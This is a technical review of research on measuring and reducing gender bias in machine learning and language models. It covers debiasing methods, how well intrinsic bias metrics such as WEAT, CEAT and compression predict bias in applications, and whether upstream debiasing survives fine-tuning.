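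The main experiment used census records, not text, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| | Women, before → after | Men, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Lower earners wrongly predicted to earn more | 2.5% → 6.5% | 9.2% → 7.0% |
| High earners missed | 44.9% → 44.6% | 36.7% → 43.5% |

The error rates became nearly equal, but high-earning women gained almost nothing. The debiased model correctly identified 327 of the 590 high-earning women in the test data, up from 325, and 222 fewer high-earning men than before. A firm that used such a model to select people would equalise its error rates mostly by overlooking more men.

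The method needs a gender label, or some substitute for one, for every training example. It can also be hard to train. Zhang and colleagues call it "touchy", and until they increased α gradually during training, their models tended to settle near equal prediction rates instead of equal error rates. They prove that the method reaches its fairness target under conditions that they acknowledge neural networks mostly do not meet. They also tested the method on word analogies, but left open whether the debiased embeddings would be useful for other tasks.

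### Limiting the ratio in a batch of predictions

Constrained prediction requires no retraining. Zhao and colleagues proposed it in 2017 to reduce amplification in the photograph task. For each activity, they required the share of one gender among the predictions to stay close to its share b* in the training data:

b* − 0.05 ≤ predicted share ≤ b* + 0.05

Women were 66% of the cooks in the training data, so the limits are 61% and 71%. The system had labelled 84 of every 100 cooks as women, so at least 13 of those labels would have to change.

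To choose which labels to change, the algorithm labels every image as usual and checks the ratios. Where a gender exceeds its limit, the algorithm applies a small penalty to that label's score and labels the images again, for up to 100 rounds. The first labels to change are those where the scores for "woman" and "man" were closest. The penalty ignores what an image shows, so it can turn a correct label into a wrong one.

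Average amplification on the test images fell by 40.5%, from 0.042 to 0.025. In a second task, recognising objects in photographs of people, it fell by 47.5%, from 0.040 to 0.021. Accuracy hardly changed in either task. But the algorithm often failed to meet its own limits. The number of activities outside them fell only from 149 to 102, and women's share of the cooks fell only from 84% to 80%.

The method works on a large batch of inputs with a fixed set of possible labels, including gender. It therefore doesn't suit a recruitment tool that assesses one CV at a time, or a chatbot, which has no fixed set of outputs. Someone also has to choose the target ratio. Zhao and colleagues took theirs from the training data, aiming only to stop the system from adding to the existing skew. Even if the method worked perfectly, about two-thirds of the cooks would still be labelled female. A target of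 50% would remove that skew from the predictions, but would force mistakes wherever the people in the images were not evenly split.

### Telling a translator who is speaking

Some systems need more information about gender. "I am happy" becomes *je suis heureux* in French if the speaker is a man and *je suis heureuse* if the speaker is a woman, but the English sentence does not indicate the speaker's gender. A translation system without that information tends to choose whichever form was more common in its training data.

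Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, added a tag for the speaker's gender to the start of each English sentence, as in "FEMALE Madam President, as a...". The system learns during training how the tag relates to the translation. Their data came from European Parliament debates, where men spoke about two-thirds of the sentences. They trained systems with and without the tags to translate English into ten languages, and scored them by BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

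French improved from 37.82 to 39.26 BLEU. Italian and Danish improved by about 0.3, Finnish got worse by 0.47, and the other six languages showed no significant change. These included Spanish, which marks the speaker's gender on adjectives much as French does. On French sentences containing "I", the gain was 1.25 for female speakers and 0.66 for male speakers, which fits the idea that the untagged system favoured men. However, BLEU is a poor measure of gender agreement because one wrong ending barely affects the score. The tagged system still used the masculine form of "embarrassed" for a woman.

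The tags also changed word choice. Vanmassenhove and colleagues report that men in the data used *crois* ("believe") relatively more often than women did, and that it expresses more confidence than *pense* ("think"). They regard matching such habits as an advantage, but it could equally introduce new bias if the translation makes a woman sound less certain than she was.

Tagging requires knowing the speaker's gender, which is available in parliamentary records but not for an anonymous sentence typed into a website. A single tag is also ambiguous when a sentence mentions several people. Saunders, Sallis and Byrne (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation Doesn't Translate Gender Coreference Right Unless You Make It*, found that simple approaches can apply one person's gender to others in the same sentence. They instead tagged individual words for translation into Spanish and German, and proposed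 a way to test translations that use non-binary endings. A person or another program must still work out whose gender is known, and that program may have its own coreference bias.

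## Whether bias measured inside a model predicts bias in an application

Researchers have judged many debiasing methods only by intrinsic metrics such as WEAT. To someone building a recruitment tool, a lower WEAT score matters only if the tool then treats women and men more equally. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues counted 34 papers at computational linguistics and fairness conferences since January 2020 that used WEAT or its sentence version. They tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in applications.

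### Making embeddings more and less biased

A handful of ordinary embeddings would give too few data points, so the researchers produced many versions of each, some less biased than the original and some more. They measured every version with WEAT and trained a task system on top of it, keeping the vectors fixed. They then measured the gender gaps in the system's precision and recall (the true positive rate). If WEAT predicted bias in applications well, these gaps would grow and shrink with the WEAT score.

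They changed the bias in two ways. First, they removed less than 5% of the text before training the embedding. Removing sentences that fit a stereotype, such as "She was a talented housekeeper", reduces the bias, and removing sentences that go against one increases it. Second, they used Attract-Repel, which edits the finished vectors, for example by moving "she" away from "housekeeper" and towards "analyst", or the reverse. They avoided projection because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves a word's neighbours mostly unchanged, and they expected it to improve WEAT without affecting the application.

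The researchers used two embedding algorithms, word2vec and fastText. Word2vec gives each word its own vector, while fastText also uses the word's letter sequences, so "childish" shares parts with "child". The tasks were coreference resolution in English, tested on WinoBias, and hate-speech detection in English and Spanish tweets. The researchers labelled a test set of 10,000 English tweets by hand as aimed at men, at women or at neither.

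| Task | Correlation with WEAT, word2vec | Correlation with WEAT, fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, English | Moderate positive, for precision and recall | None |
| Hate speech, English | None overall | None overall |
| Hate speech, Spanish | None | Moderate negative, for precision |

No correlation between bias measured inside a model and bias in an application held across tasks, languages and algorithms. The one clear positive result came from WinoBias, the task that most resembles WEAT. Both use common career words, so moving female words closer to career words directly helps a system link "she" to the right job. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues suspect that fastText behaved differently because a word's vector is harder to edit when it shares parts with many other words' vectors, but they did not test this separately.

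The English hate-speech result combines two opposite trends. When the researchers edited the finished vectors, the recall gap tended to rise with WEAT, but when they edited the text, it tended to fall as WEAT rose. The gap varied only slightly in either case, but lowering WEAT could still narrow it with one method and widen it with the other.

The detectors also differed before anyone modified the embeddings. Precision was 10 percentage points higher for hate speech aimed at men than for hate speech aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with word2vec. With both embeddings, recall was 6 points lower for hate speech aimed at men. A score that perfectly predicted this recall gap would be the same for both embeddings, so it could not predict the difference in precision.

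In Spanish, hate speech against women was easier to detect than other hate speech, so the detectors had no performance gap against women to begin with. The researchers also tested for bias against migrants in Spanish, but the results were no more consistent.

### Comparing pretrained models

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues tested only embeddings that give each word one fixed vector. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 pretrained models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used two intrinsic metrics, CEAT and ILPS, which measure how strongly a model associates a group with pleasant or unpleasant words. CEAT adapts WEAT to pretrained models by taking each word's vectors from many natural sentences. ILPS measures how much naming a group, as in "The woman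 is ___", raises the probability of a word such as "happy".

To measure bias in applications, they fine-tuned the models to detect toxic comments and hate speech, then compared false positive rates for texts that mention different groups. They also had the models continue sentences from Wikipedia and used other classifiers to score the results for toxicity and sentiment. A model's bias on each metric was the variance of its scores across groups, which is zero if every group has the same score. The table gives the correlations for gender.

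| Bias in the application | CEAT | ILPS |
|---|---|---|
| False positives, toxic comments | −0.12 | 0.26 |
| False positives, hate speech | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 | −0.28 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 | 0.54 |

StereoSet did no better, as its gender scores had correlations of −0.32 and −0.21 with two measures of stereotyping in the generated text. Only 12 of the 19 models were suitable for generating text, and with that few, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, so even the 0.54 in the table could be due to chance.

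In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) compared five models on five intrinsic metrics and three extrinsic ones, which came from the biography task and WinoBias. A few pairs of metrics were strongly correlated, including the biography-task gap and one variant of WEAT. CrowS-Pairs was less closely related to two of the extrinsic metrics. Overall, they found "no tangible evidence" that intrinsic bias is related to extrinsic bias, and they recommend testing the application itself.

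Neither comparison provides much evidence about causes. BERT and GPT-2 differ in size, training text and design, any of which could affect one score and not the other. With only five models, a single unusual one can also create or hide a correlation. Changing one embedding at a time, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did, is a better test of whether reducing intrinsic bias makes an application fairer.

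### A probe that does better than word associations

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, also kept to one model at a time but worked in the other direction. They debiased the data for a task, fine-tuned RoBERTa on it, and then looked at what had changed inside the model. For the biography task they used four training sets:

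- the original biographies
- "scrubbed" biographies, without first names and gendered words
- a subsampled set, with biographies removed until every occupation had as many women as men
- an oversampled set, with biographies repeated to the same end

Besides CEAT, they used a probe-based score called compression. Recording the gender of 1,000 people takes 1,000 bits, one per person. If a probe's predictions from the model's vectors reduce this to 250 bits, the compression is 4. The probe trains on growing portions of the data, starting with 2%, and its early mistakes lower the score. A high score therefore means that gender is easy to learn from the vectors.

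The bias columns in the table below give the correlation between an occupation's true positive rate gap and women's share of that occupation. For the last column, the researchers froze each fine-tuned model and replaced its final classification layer with a new one trained on the original biographies.

| Training data | CEAT | Compression | Bias | Bias with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
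| Original | 0.22 | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 0.29 | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 0.22 | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 0.23 | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

CEAT hardly distinguished the four models. Compression did, but at first it was also a poor predictor of bias in the task. Subsampling reduced that bias most, yet left compression close to its original level. When Orgad and colleagues replaced the final layer, most of the bias that subsampling had removed came back. They call this superficial debiasing. They recommend compression as a general indicator of gender bias in language models, and add that it can expose superficial debiasing, which might otherwise lead someone to reuse a model for another task in the belief that it is debiased.

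Compression accounted for 5% of the variation in the total size of the true positive rate gaps before the change of final layer, and 45% afterwards. Most other extrinsic metrics followed the same pattern, but for the total false positive rate gap the figure fell from 35% to 5%. CEAT never accounted for more than 8% of the variation in any extrinsic metric.

In coreference resolution, compression accounted for 82% of the variation in the WinoBias gap and CEAT for 25%. Most of the relationship between compression and the gap comes from a single contrast. The two training sets that included gender-swapped copies gave compressions of about 1.5 and gaps of about 2.4 points, while the two without them gave compressions of about 2.0 and gaps of about 7. Compression clearly separates models trained on swapped copies from the rest, but these results are little evidence of whether it could rank models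 that differ less. On the biographies, the results were weaker for a second model, DeBERTa, with compression accounting for at most 25% of the variation in any extrinsic metric, even with a new final layer.

Compression, like Zakizadeh and Pilehvar's probe scores, does not separate stereotypes from gender stated in the text. An untrained RoBERTa with random weights had a compression of 5.61 on the biographies, higher than the model fine-tuned on the original data. Scrubbing reduced compression to less than half that of the subsampled model, but the two models had almost the same bias once they had new final layers.

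### When intrinsic tests disagree about the same method

If intrinsic metrics all measured the same bias, they should agree on whether a debiasing method reduces it. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested five methods on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and SEAT, the version of WEAT that uses simple sentences. Four were further training on gender-swapped text, further training with more dropout, INLP and SENT-DEBIAS. The fifth, Self-Debias, prompts the model to produce discriminatory text, then lowers the probability of the words that the prompt made more likely.

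The SEAT figures are average absolute effect sizes, ideally 0. For the other two tests, the ideal is 50.

| | BERT: SEAT | BERT: StereoSet | BERT: CrowS-Pairs | GPT-2: SEAT | GPT-2: StereoSet | GPT-2: CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.620 | 60.3 | 57.3 | 0.113 | 62.7 | 56.9 |
| Swapped text | 0.722 | 59.6 | 56.1 | 0.480 | 64.0 | 56.9 |
| Dropout | 0.765 | 60.7 | 55.3 | 0.476 | 63.4 | 57.6 |
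| INLP | 0.204 | 57.3 | 51.2 | 0.119 | 60.2 | 53.4 |
| SENT-DEBIAS | 0.434 | 59.4 | 52.3 | 0.251 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Self-Debias | – | 59.3 | 52.3 | – | 60.8 | 56.1 |

Training BERT on swapped text made it more biased on SEAT but slightly less biased on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. More dropout made BERT worse on SEAT and StereoSet but better on CrowS-Pairs. The results conflicted most for SENT-DEBIAS in GPT-2, which gave the best StereoSet score of any method but more than doubled the SEAT score.

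Some of these disagreements are tiny. CrowS-Pairs has 262 gender pairs, so BERT's improvement after training on swapped text amounts to three pairs, and GPT-2's improvement under SENT-DEBIAS to two. GPT-2 improved much more on StereoSet, but SENT-DEBIAS also raised its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, from 30.2 to 65.5. Random guessing would score 50 on StereoSet, which counts as unbiased, so some of the apparent debiasing may just be a loss of language ability.

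None of SEAT's six tests detected significant gender bias in the unmodified GPT-2, although the other two benchmarks did detect bias. Meade and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt SEAT. All three benchmarks do show that INLP substantially reduced bias in BERT.

Meade and colleagues rated Self-Debias the strongest method overall, but they could not test it with SEAT because it changes only a model's output, not its vectors. A metric based on vectors would give a model the same score with and without Self-Debias, no matter how much less biased the model's text became.

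### Different kinds of bias

One reason for weak correlations is that the two metrics may measure different things. The pleasant and unpleasant words in CEAT concern sentiment, for example, whereas a toxicity detector detects insults and threats. Cao and colleagues tested this by replacing CEAT's word lists with 20 toxic words, such as "stupid" and "garbage", and 20 non-toxic ones, all taken from a collection of online comments. For gender, the correlation with toxicity in generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91.

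A correlation that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 12 models. But the same change barely helped with the two fine-tuned classifiers. The correlation went from −0.12 to 0.04 for toxic comments and from −0.12 to 0.17 for hate speech. The correlation with sentiment fell from −0.03 to −0.46, which fits the idea that a word list has to match what the application metric measures. Matching the kind of bias can evidently matter a great deal, but it was not enough to predict bias in the fine-tuned classifiers.

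### Mismatched words, groups and texts

Two metrics can target the same bias and still test for it with unsuitable words. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found this problem in an existing Spanish translation of WEAT. Nearly all of its nouns for science and for art were grammatically feminine, such as *ciencia* and *novela*, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors regardless of meaning. Names such as Amy, common in the US, were rare in Spanish and sounded upper-class. The researchers built new lists with balanced grammatical gender, but still found no positive correlation between the two metrics.

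Cao and colleagues recalculated the StereoSet correlations for race using only groups that appeared in both datasets. One rose from −0.08 to 0.19 and the other from −0.18 to 0.08. When they used StereoSet's sentences as prompts for the generated text, a correlation rose from −0.18 to 0.02. All three changes were in the expected direction, but none of the new correlations was statistically distinguishable from zero.

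The choice of text mattered much more in an experiment by Orgad and Belinkov, who reused the compression score and the RoBERTa models fine-tuned on biographies. After the models were given new final layers, this score had been most strongly related to the sufficiency gap, which compares the true occupations of women and men who received the same predicted occupation. Compression accounted for 57% of the variation in that gap (r² = 0.567) when the probe used biographies, but 2.5% (r² = 0.025) when it used WinoBias sentences. With WinoBias sentences, compression accounted for 3% or less of the variation in each of the nine extrinsic metrics they checked.

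Changing the text may also have changed what the probe measured. In the earlier study, the probe on biographies predicted the gender of the person described, while the probe on WinoBias predicted the stereotypical gender of an occupation from sentences with the pronouns hidden. If Orgad and Belinkov kept that procedure, their result reflects a mismatch in both the data and what the probe measures. In March 2026, researchers reported a consistent association between intrinsic and extrinsic bias when they used identical prompts for both, which would fit either explanation.

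If an intrinsic metric works only on texts from the task itself, developers need task texts with gender labels to use it. Developers who also have the correct answers for those texts, as with the biographies, can calculate the true positive rate gap directly, so the intrinsic metric loses much of its convenience.

### Noisy measurements

Random error in either metric weakens the correlation between them. If reliability means the share of the variation in a metric's scores that is not noise, then

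observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one metric × reliability of the other)

With a true correlation of 0.8 and two metrics that are each half noise, researchers would observe a correlation of only 0.4.

Delobelle and colleagues found that seemingly trivial choices affect intrinsic scores. They measured BERT's gender bias with 20 random selections of occupation words, placing the words in supposedly neutral sentences such as "This is the ___" and "The ___ is here". If the sentences were neutral, the selections would rank in the same order of bias whichever sentence was used. But the scores from some pairs of sentences were only weakly correlated, and others were negatively correlated. The scores were more consistent when the researchers used the vector of the tested word instead of the vector BERT assigns to the whole sentence, so part of the problem can be fixed.

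Application metrics are also unstable. Cao and colleagues had GPT-2 continue five sentences about Islam 100 times each. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.5 to 1 increased the share of continuations classed as negative from 4.6% to 15.6%. This example concerns religion, but temperature also affects any measure of gender bias based on sampled text.

In the English hate-speech results, the correlation with recall was positive for one way of editing the embedding and negative for the other. Noise is a poor explanation for this difference, because it pulls correlations towards zero without reversing them.

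### Bias that comes from the task data

An application can also acquire bias from sources other than the association an intrinsic metric measures. Orgad and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. Besides their fine-tuned models, they trained a simple classifier on top of a frozen RoBERTa, so the language model itself could not change. The correlation between the true positive rate gap and women's share of an occupation was 0.84 with the original biographies but 0.16 with the subsampled ones, and accuracy rose slightly, from 82.4% to 83.1%.

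Both systems used the same language model, so they would score the same on every intrinsic metric. The difference in bias came entirely from the data used to train the classifier, so better word lists, matching texts and less noise would not help predict which system was biased.

This also helps explain why compression became more informative once the models had new final layers. At first, the classifiers had learned from different training sets, which directly affected their bias. The new layers all learned from the same original biographies, so more of the remaining variation came from the models underneath. An intrinsic score measured on suitable text may therefore help a developer choose between two models that will be trained on the same task data, but it is a poor predictor of how biased the finished application will be.

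## What happens when a system is trained on top of a debiased component

A developer who debiases a pretrained model usually trains it again on data for a particular task. This second round can preserve, weaken or undo the improvement. If the improvement lasts, one organisation could debias a model once and everybody who adapts it would benefit.

Researchers cite two experiments on opposite sides of this question. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) concluded in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* that the benefit of debiasing carries over to new tasks. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) found in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* that it mostly doesn't. Their results for gender bias are more similar than these conclusions suggest.

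### Debiasing on one task, then training on another

Jin and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias. They then replaced the final classification layer and fine-tuned the whole model on another dataset without further debiasing.

The first stage had two debiasing methods, training against an adversary and explanation regularisation. Explanation regularisation measures the importance φ of a word such as "muslim" by how much the model's prediction changes when the word is deleted, and adds a penalty proportional to φ² to the loss. This method did not work for gender, so the gender experiments used the adversary.

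The table compares the result with direct training on the second dataset and with ordinary transfer, which uses both training stages without debiasing. The hate-speech rows give the sum of the absolute differences between the false positive rate for each of 25 group names and the overall rate. The toxicity row gives the percentage of tweets in African American English, nearly all of them harmless, that the classifier did not flag as toxic. The last row gives the WinoBias gap in F1.

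| First task → second task | Direct training | Ordinary transfer | Transfer after debiasing | Debiasing on the second task itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Stormfront → Gab (lower is better) | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Hate speech, Gab → Stormfront (lower is better) | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Toxicity, one set of tweets → another (higher is better) | 78.8 | 79.0 | 81.2 | 77.5 |
| Biographies → pronoun resolution (lower is better) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.3 | – |

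Debiasing beforehand gave better scores than ordinary transfer in every row. But in the hate-speech rows, ordinary transfer achieved about three-quarters of the improvement over direct training without any debiasing, so most of the improvement came from the extra training data. The remaining differences of 1.8 and 1.4 points are small compared with the variation between runs. Better evidence comes from a second test, on harmless New York Times sentences that mention a group. In the Gab-to-Stormfront transfer, the share of these sentences not flagged as hate speech rose from 77.0% to 81.2%, and repeated runs varied by only about one point.

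The gender result is weaker. Training a model on biographies before training it to resolve pronouns made its pronoun resolution more biased, and debiasing during the biography training removed only about half of the added bias. A developer who wanted the least biased pronoun resolver would therefore have done better to skip the biographies. The reduction from debiasing is also uncertain, because each score comes from only three runs and the debiased runs varied by 1.4 points.

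Jin and colleagues also used a different half of the biographies for each stage. The average true positive rate gap was 13.8 points with direct training, 12.6 with ordinary transfer and 12.0 with transfer after debiasing. Debiasing during the second stage reduced the gap to 9.6. In another experiment, a model debiased for group names, dialect and gender together reached a WinoBias gap of 4.9, but that figure comes from a single run, because the other five runs did not produce a working pronoun resolver.

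Freezing the debiased model, so that only the new classification layer learns, does not reliably protect the improvement. It reduced bias in one hate-speech transfer and increased it in the other. In the toxicity transfer, the share of harmless tweets left unflagged fell from 81.2% to 64.8%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen model can't adapt to the new task, so the new layer relies on simple and misleading cues.

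### Changing the pretrained model and watching the gap

Steed and colleagues tested what they called the bias transfer hypothesis, the idea that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining pass into its behaviour after fine-tuning. They altered RoBERTa, fine-tuned it to predict occupations from biographies without pronouns, and checked whether the alterations changed the resulting classifier.

Their upstream measure was the model's preference for "she" or "he" in sentences such as "___ is a surgeon", adjusted for how probable each pronoun is when the occupation is hidden. Their downstream measure was the true positive rate for women divided by the rate for men. They altered the model in three ways:

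- adding random noise to its word vectors
- removing the gender subspace with SENT-DEBIAS, the projection method for pretrained models, at strengths up to 50 times the standard one
- replacing all its weights with random numbers, so that it had no pretraining

SENT-DEBIAS reduced the upstream bias, but the classifier's bias changed little. At every debiasing strength, surgeons with "he" biographies were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as surgeons with "she" biographies. Across the 28 occupations, the gender gaps in correct classification at the highest strength had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the unmodified model.

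The model with random weights is even stronger evidence. It was trained only on the biographies, yet its gaps correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained model. Its accuracy was lower (80.4% against 86.3%), but it disadvantaged women and men in largely the same occupations. The biographies alone were therefore enough to produce the pattern. The correlation would also be high if every gap had shrunk by the same proportion, but the surgeon ratio shows that the size of the gaps hardly changed.

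Upstream and downstream bias did go together in the unmodified model, with a correlation of 0.43 across occupations. To find out why, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression:

log(TPR ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × women's share of the biographies + controls

The controls account for differences between test sentences and, where several models are combined, between models. If pretraining were the main source of the gaps, β₁ would be positive and large.

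| | Upstream bias (β₁) | Women's share (β₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified RoBERTa | −0.068 | 0.485 |
| After SENT-DEBIAS | −0.058 | 0.458 |
| Random weights | −0.013 | 0.739 |
| All pretrained versions | −0.018 | 0.633 |

In the last row, an occupation with 10 percentage points more women has a ratio about 6.5% more favourable to women. Lowering the upstream score by 0.3, about as much as SENT-DEBIAS did for nurses, is associated with a change of only 0.5% in the ratio, in the wrong direction. With the unmodified model, upstream bias alone explained 3% of the variation in the downstream gaps, and adding women's share raised that to 50%. The original correlation seems to exist because the pretraining web pages and the fine-tuning biographies contain the same stereotypes.

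The regression's standard errors are probably too small. For the unmodified model, the 140 observations are 28 occupations measured with five test sentences each, and the downstream gap is the same for all five. The negative sign of β₁ therefore deserves little weight.

*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) repeated most of the experiment with BERT. As before, noise and random weights left the downstream gaps mostly unchanged, and the fine-tuning data explained more of those gaps than upstream bias did.

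### Why balancing the biographies did not help

Although women's share of an occupation predicts the gap well, making the shares equal has little effect on it. When Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had as many women as men, the gaps hardly changed (a correlation of 0.94 with the original ones). They explain that the counts are only a proxy for the bias in the data. Removing some biographies does not change how the rest describe women and men.

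A gap can remain even with perfect balance. In an invented example, each of four groups has 100 people, and the word "care" is the only evidence about their jobs.

| | Mention "care" | Do not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 80 | 20 |
| Male nurses | 80 | 20 |
| Female surgeons | 50 | 50 |
| Male surgeons | 20 | 80 |

Of the people who mention "care", 160 are nurses and 70 are surgeons, so the classifier makes the fewest errors by labelling them all as nurses. It labels everyone else as a surgeon. It correctly labels 80% of the male surgeons but only 50% of the female ones, although it has no access to gender and the data are balanced.

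If this explanation is right, removing the revealing words should work better than removing people from the data. Baksi and colleagues used BERT's vectors to find words close to "he" or "she" that were common in the biographies, then deleted the top 75. This narrowed the gap for every occupation in the pretrained model, where balancing had again failed. A drawback is that some of the deleted words may also describe the person's work.

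However, Orgad and colleagues reduced bias by balancing the same dataset, also with RoBERTa. Their biographies still contained names and pronouns, which no longer help predict occupation once the data is balanced. Steed and colleagues had already deleted the pronouns, so balancing may have had less bias left to remove. The two groups also measured bias differently, and neither tested which difference explains their conflicting results. Steed and colleagues' findings alone therefore don't show that balancing never works.

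### How far the two experiments disagree

The two experiments had nearly the same results on gender. Jin and colleagues found a small benefit when both stages used biographies, and no benefit over direct training when the task changed. Their clearest successes were with group names and dialect, where a short list of words causes many of the errors and a model can learn to give those words less weight. But the clues to gender in a biography are spread across hobbies, specialties and phrasing.

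Steed and colleagues also found more transfer in toxicity detection than in the biographies. They tested 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "jewish". If a term's negative sentiment score in the pretrained model was one standard deviation higher, its false positive rate after fine-tuning was about 3.7% higher. If the share of toxic comments among the fine-tuning comments that mentioned the term was ten percentage points higher, the false positive rate was 6.3% higher. The fine-tuning data still mattered more, but the pretrained model also contributed.

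SENT-DEBIAS changes only the vectors, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the whole network to do a task without relying on the unwanted information. They found that this reduced both the importance φ of group names and its gradient, which measures how much φ changes when the weights change slightly. When the gradient is small, the first steps of further training hardly affect φ, and in their measurements φ stayed low until the end of training. They checked this only for group names, so the result can't explain what happens with gender.

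Steed and colleagues wrote that their results tend to support Jin and colleagues, because debiasing by fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned in pretraining. By the same reasoning, later fine-tuning on biased data can overwrite the debiasing.

Later papers have simplified both results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), an overview, cites Jin and colleagues for the claim that upstream mitigation "is known to reduce bias transfer", which is too broad for gender. *Bias after Prompting* (2025), which studies transfer through prompts, concludes that earlier work had not shown significant transfer through fine-tuning, but this leaves out the toxicity results.

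### How fine-tuning restores a removed association

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the task data, and using gender often lowers it further. For example, 100 biographies might mention a hospital but not otherwise reveal the job. Of the 50 women, 45 are nurses and 5 are surgeons. Of the 50 men, 10 are nurses and 40 are surgeons. The best a model can do without using gender is to give everyone a 55% probability of being a nurse, for an average loss of 0.69. A model that uses gender can give the women a 90% probability and the men 20%, which lowers the average loss to 0.41. Training therefore pushes the model to use any available clue to gender.

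Clues to gender usually remain after debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg showed that projection leaves traces of gender in other coordinates. If debiasing only shrinks a gender coordinate to a tenth of its size, the new classification layer can compensate by giving it ten times the weight. Fine-tuning also adjusts the model's inner layers, so it can rebuild a distinction that debiasing removed completely, as long as the texts themselves still differ.

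Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, looked for gender information that remained in BERT and ALBERT after debiasing. They trained a probe to tell the vectors of words like "she" from those of words like "he", then applied it to stereotyped words such as "nurse" and "engineer". After ALBERT was debiased with SENT-DEBIAS, the probe's confidence was much lower, but it still predicted the stereotypical gender almost as accurately as before. A metric that measures the strength of the association would indicate that the debiasing had worked, even though a classifier trained on the vectors could still use the remaining gender information.

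The metrics also gave conflicting results. Besides SENT-DEBIAS, Tokpo and colleagues tested pretraining on gender-swapped text. They also tested Context-debias, which retrains a model until the vectors of stereotyped words are at right angles to those of gendered words. In BERT, Context-debias greatly improved the SEAT score but worsened a score based on pronoun probabilities, while SENT-DEBIAS did the reverse.

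None of the three methods by itself significantly narrowed the true positive rate gap in either of two classification tasks. Deleting or swapping gendered words in the task data did narrow it, and using swapped text in both pretraining and fine-tuning worked best. Upstream debiasing may therefore still help once the task data no longer contain the same association. By itself, SENT-DEBIAS did reduce how much the classifier's predictions changed when the researchers swapped the gendered words in a biography, but it edits the sentence vector that the classifier reads, so it is almost a change to the task system.

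Tokpo and colleagues also criticise Steed and colleagues for measuring SENT-DEBIAS with the pronoun-probability score. They argue that SENT-DEBIAS alters the pronouns more than the occupations, so the score falls almost automatically. When they reversed the score to predict the occupation from the pronoun, SENT-DEBIAS still did best. Their objection also does not apply to the experiment with random weights.

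### Bias scores during fine-tuning

Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, followed the process over time. They applied three debiasing methods to seven pretrained models. Scores on three intrinsic tests improved. They then fine-tuned the models for three tasks:

- predicting occupations from biographies
- rating sentence similarity, where "A nurse is walking" should be as close to "A man is walking" as to "A woman is walking"
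- inference, where "The accountant ate a bagel" should neither imply nor contradict "The woman ate a bagel"

Debiasing reduced bias in the similarity task but tended to increase it in the other two. The researchers then measured bias in two of the models every 500 steps during fine-tuning. It rose in both the debiased and original versions, which they interpret as relearning.

Part of that rise in bias was inevitable, because a new classification layer starts out random and can't yet do the task better for men than for women. Comparing the debiased models with the originals is more informative. The debiased models were sometimes more biased, even early in training.

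Kaneko and colleagues write that a model can relearn a bias from the task texts or from their labels, for example if annotators marked "A nurse is walking" as implying "A woman is walking". Relearning from the texts applies mainly when training includes predicting words in them, and their own task training used only the labels. They also note that the similarity data had the least skewed balance of male and female words. But that dataset was also the smallest, with 5,700 examples against 251,000 and 392,700, so models trained on it may simply have had less training in which to relearn the bias.

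Jeoung and Diesner (2022) concluded more optimistically in *What Changed?* that the effect of debiasing survives fine-tuning and even grows stronger. They debiased BERT and GPT-2 by training them further on gender-swapped text or with more dropout, then fine-tuned them on toxic comments (Jigsaw) or on online comments labelled by gender (RtGender). The table shows BERT's CrowS-Pairs scores.

| | No fine-tuning | Jigsaw | RtGender |
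|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 57.3 | 51.9 | 56.1 |
| Swapped text | 55.3 | 42.4 | 47.7 |
| Dropout | 55.7 | 48.1 | 42.0 |

Jeoung and Diesner treat lower scores as better, but the ideal score is 50. After fine-tuning on Jigsaw, the model trained on swapped text scored further from 50 than the model without debiasing. The SEAT results were different again. On one SEAT test of career and family words, the effect size after fine-tuning on RtGender was −0.27 without debiasing and 1.96 with swapped text.

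They also used causal mediation analysis, which changes one part of a network at a time to see how much of an effect passes through it. They replaced the job in a prompt such as "The engineer said that" with "woman" and measured how much the odds of "she" over "he" rose. Then they kept the original prompt and set individual neurons to the values they have when the prompt says "woman". In GPT-2, the neurons with the largest effects were concentrated in the first two layers, and these also changed most during fine-tuning.

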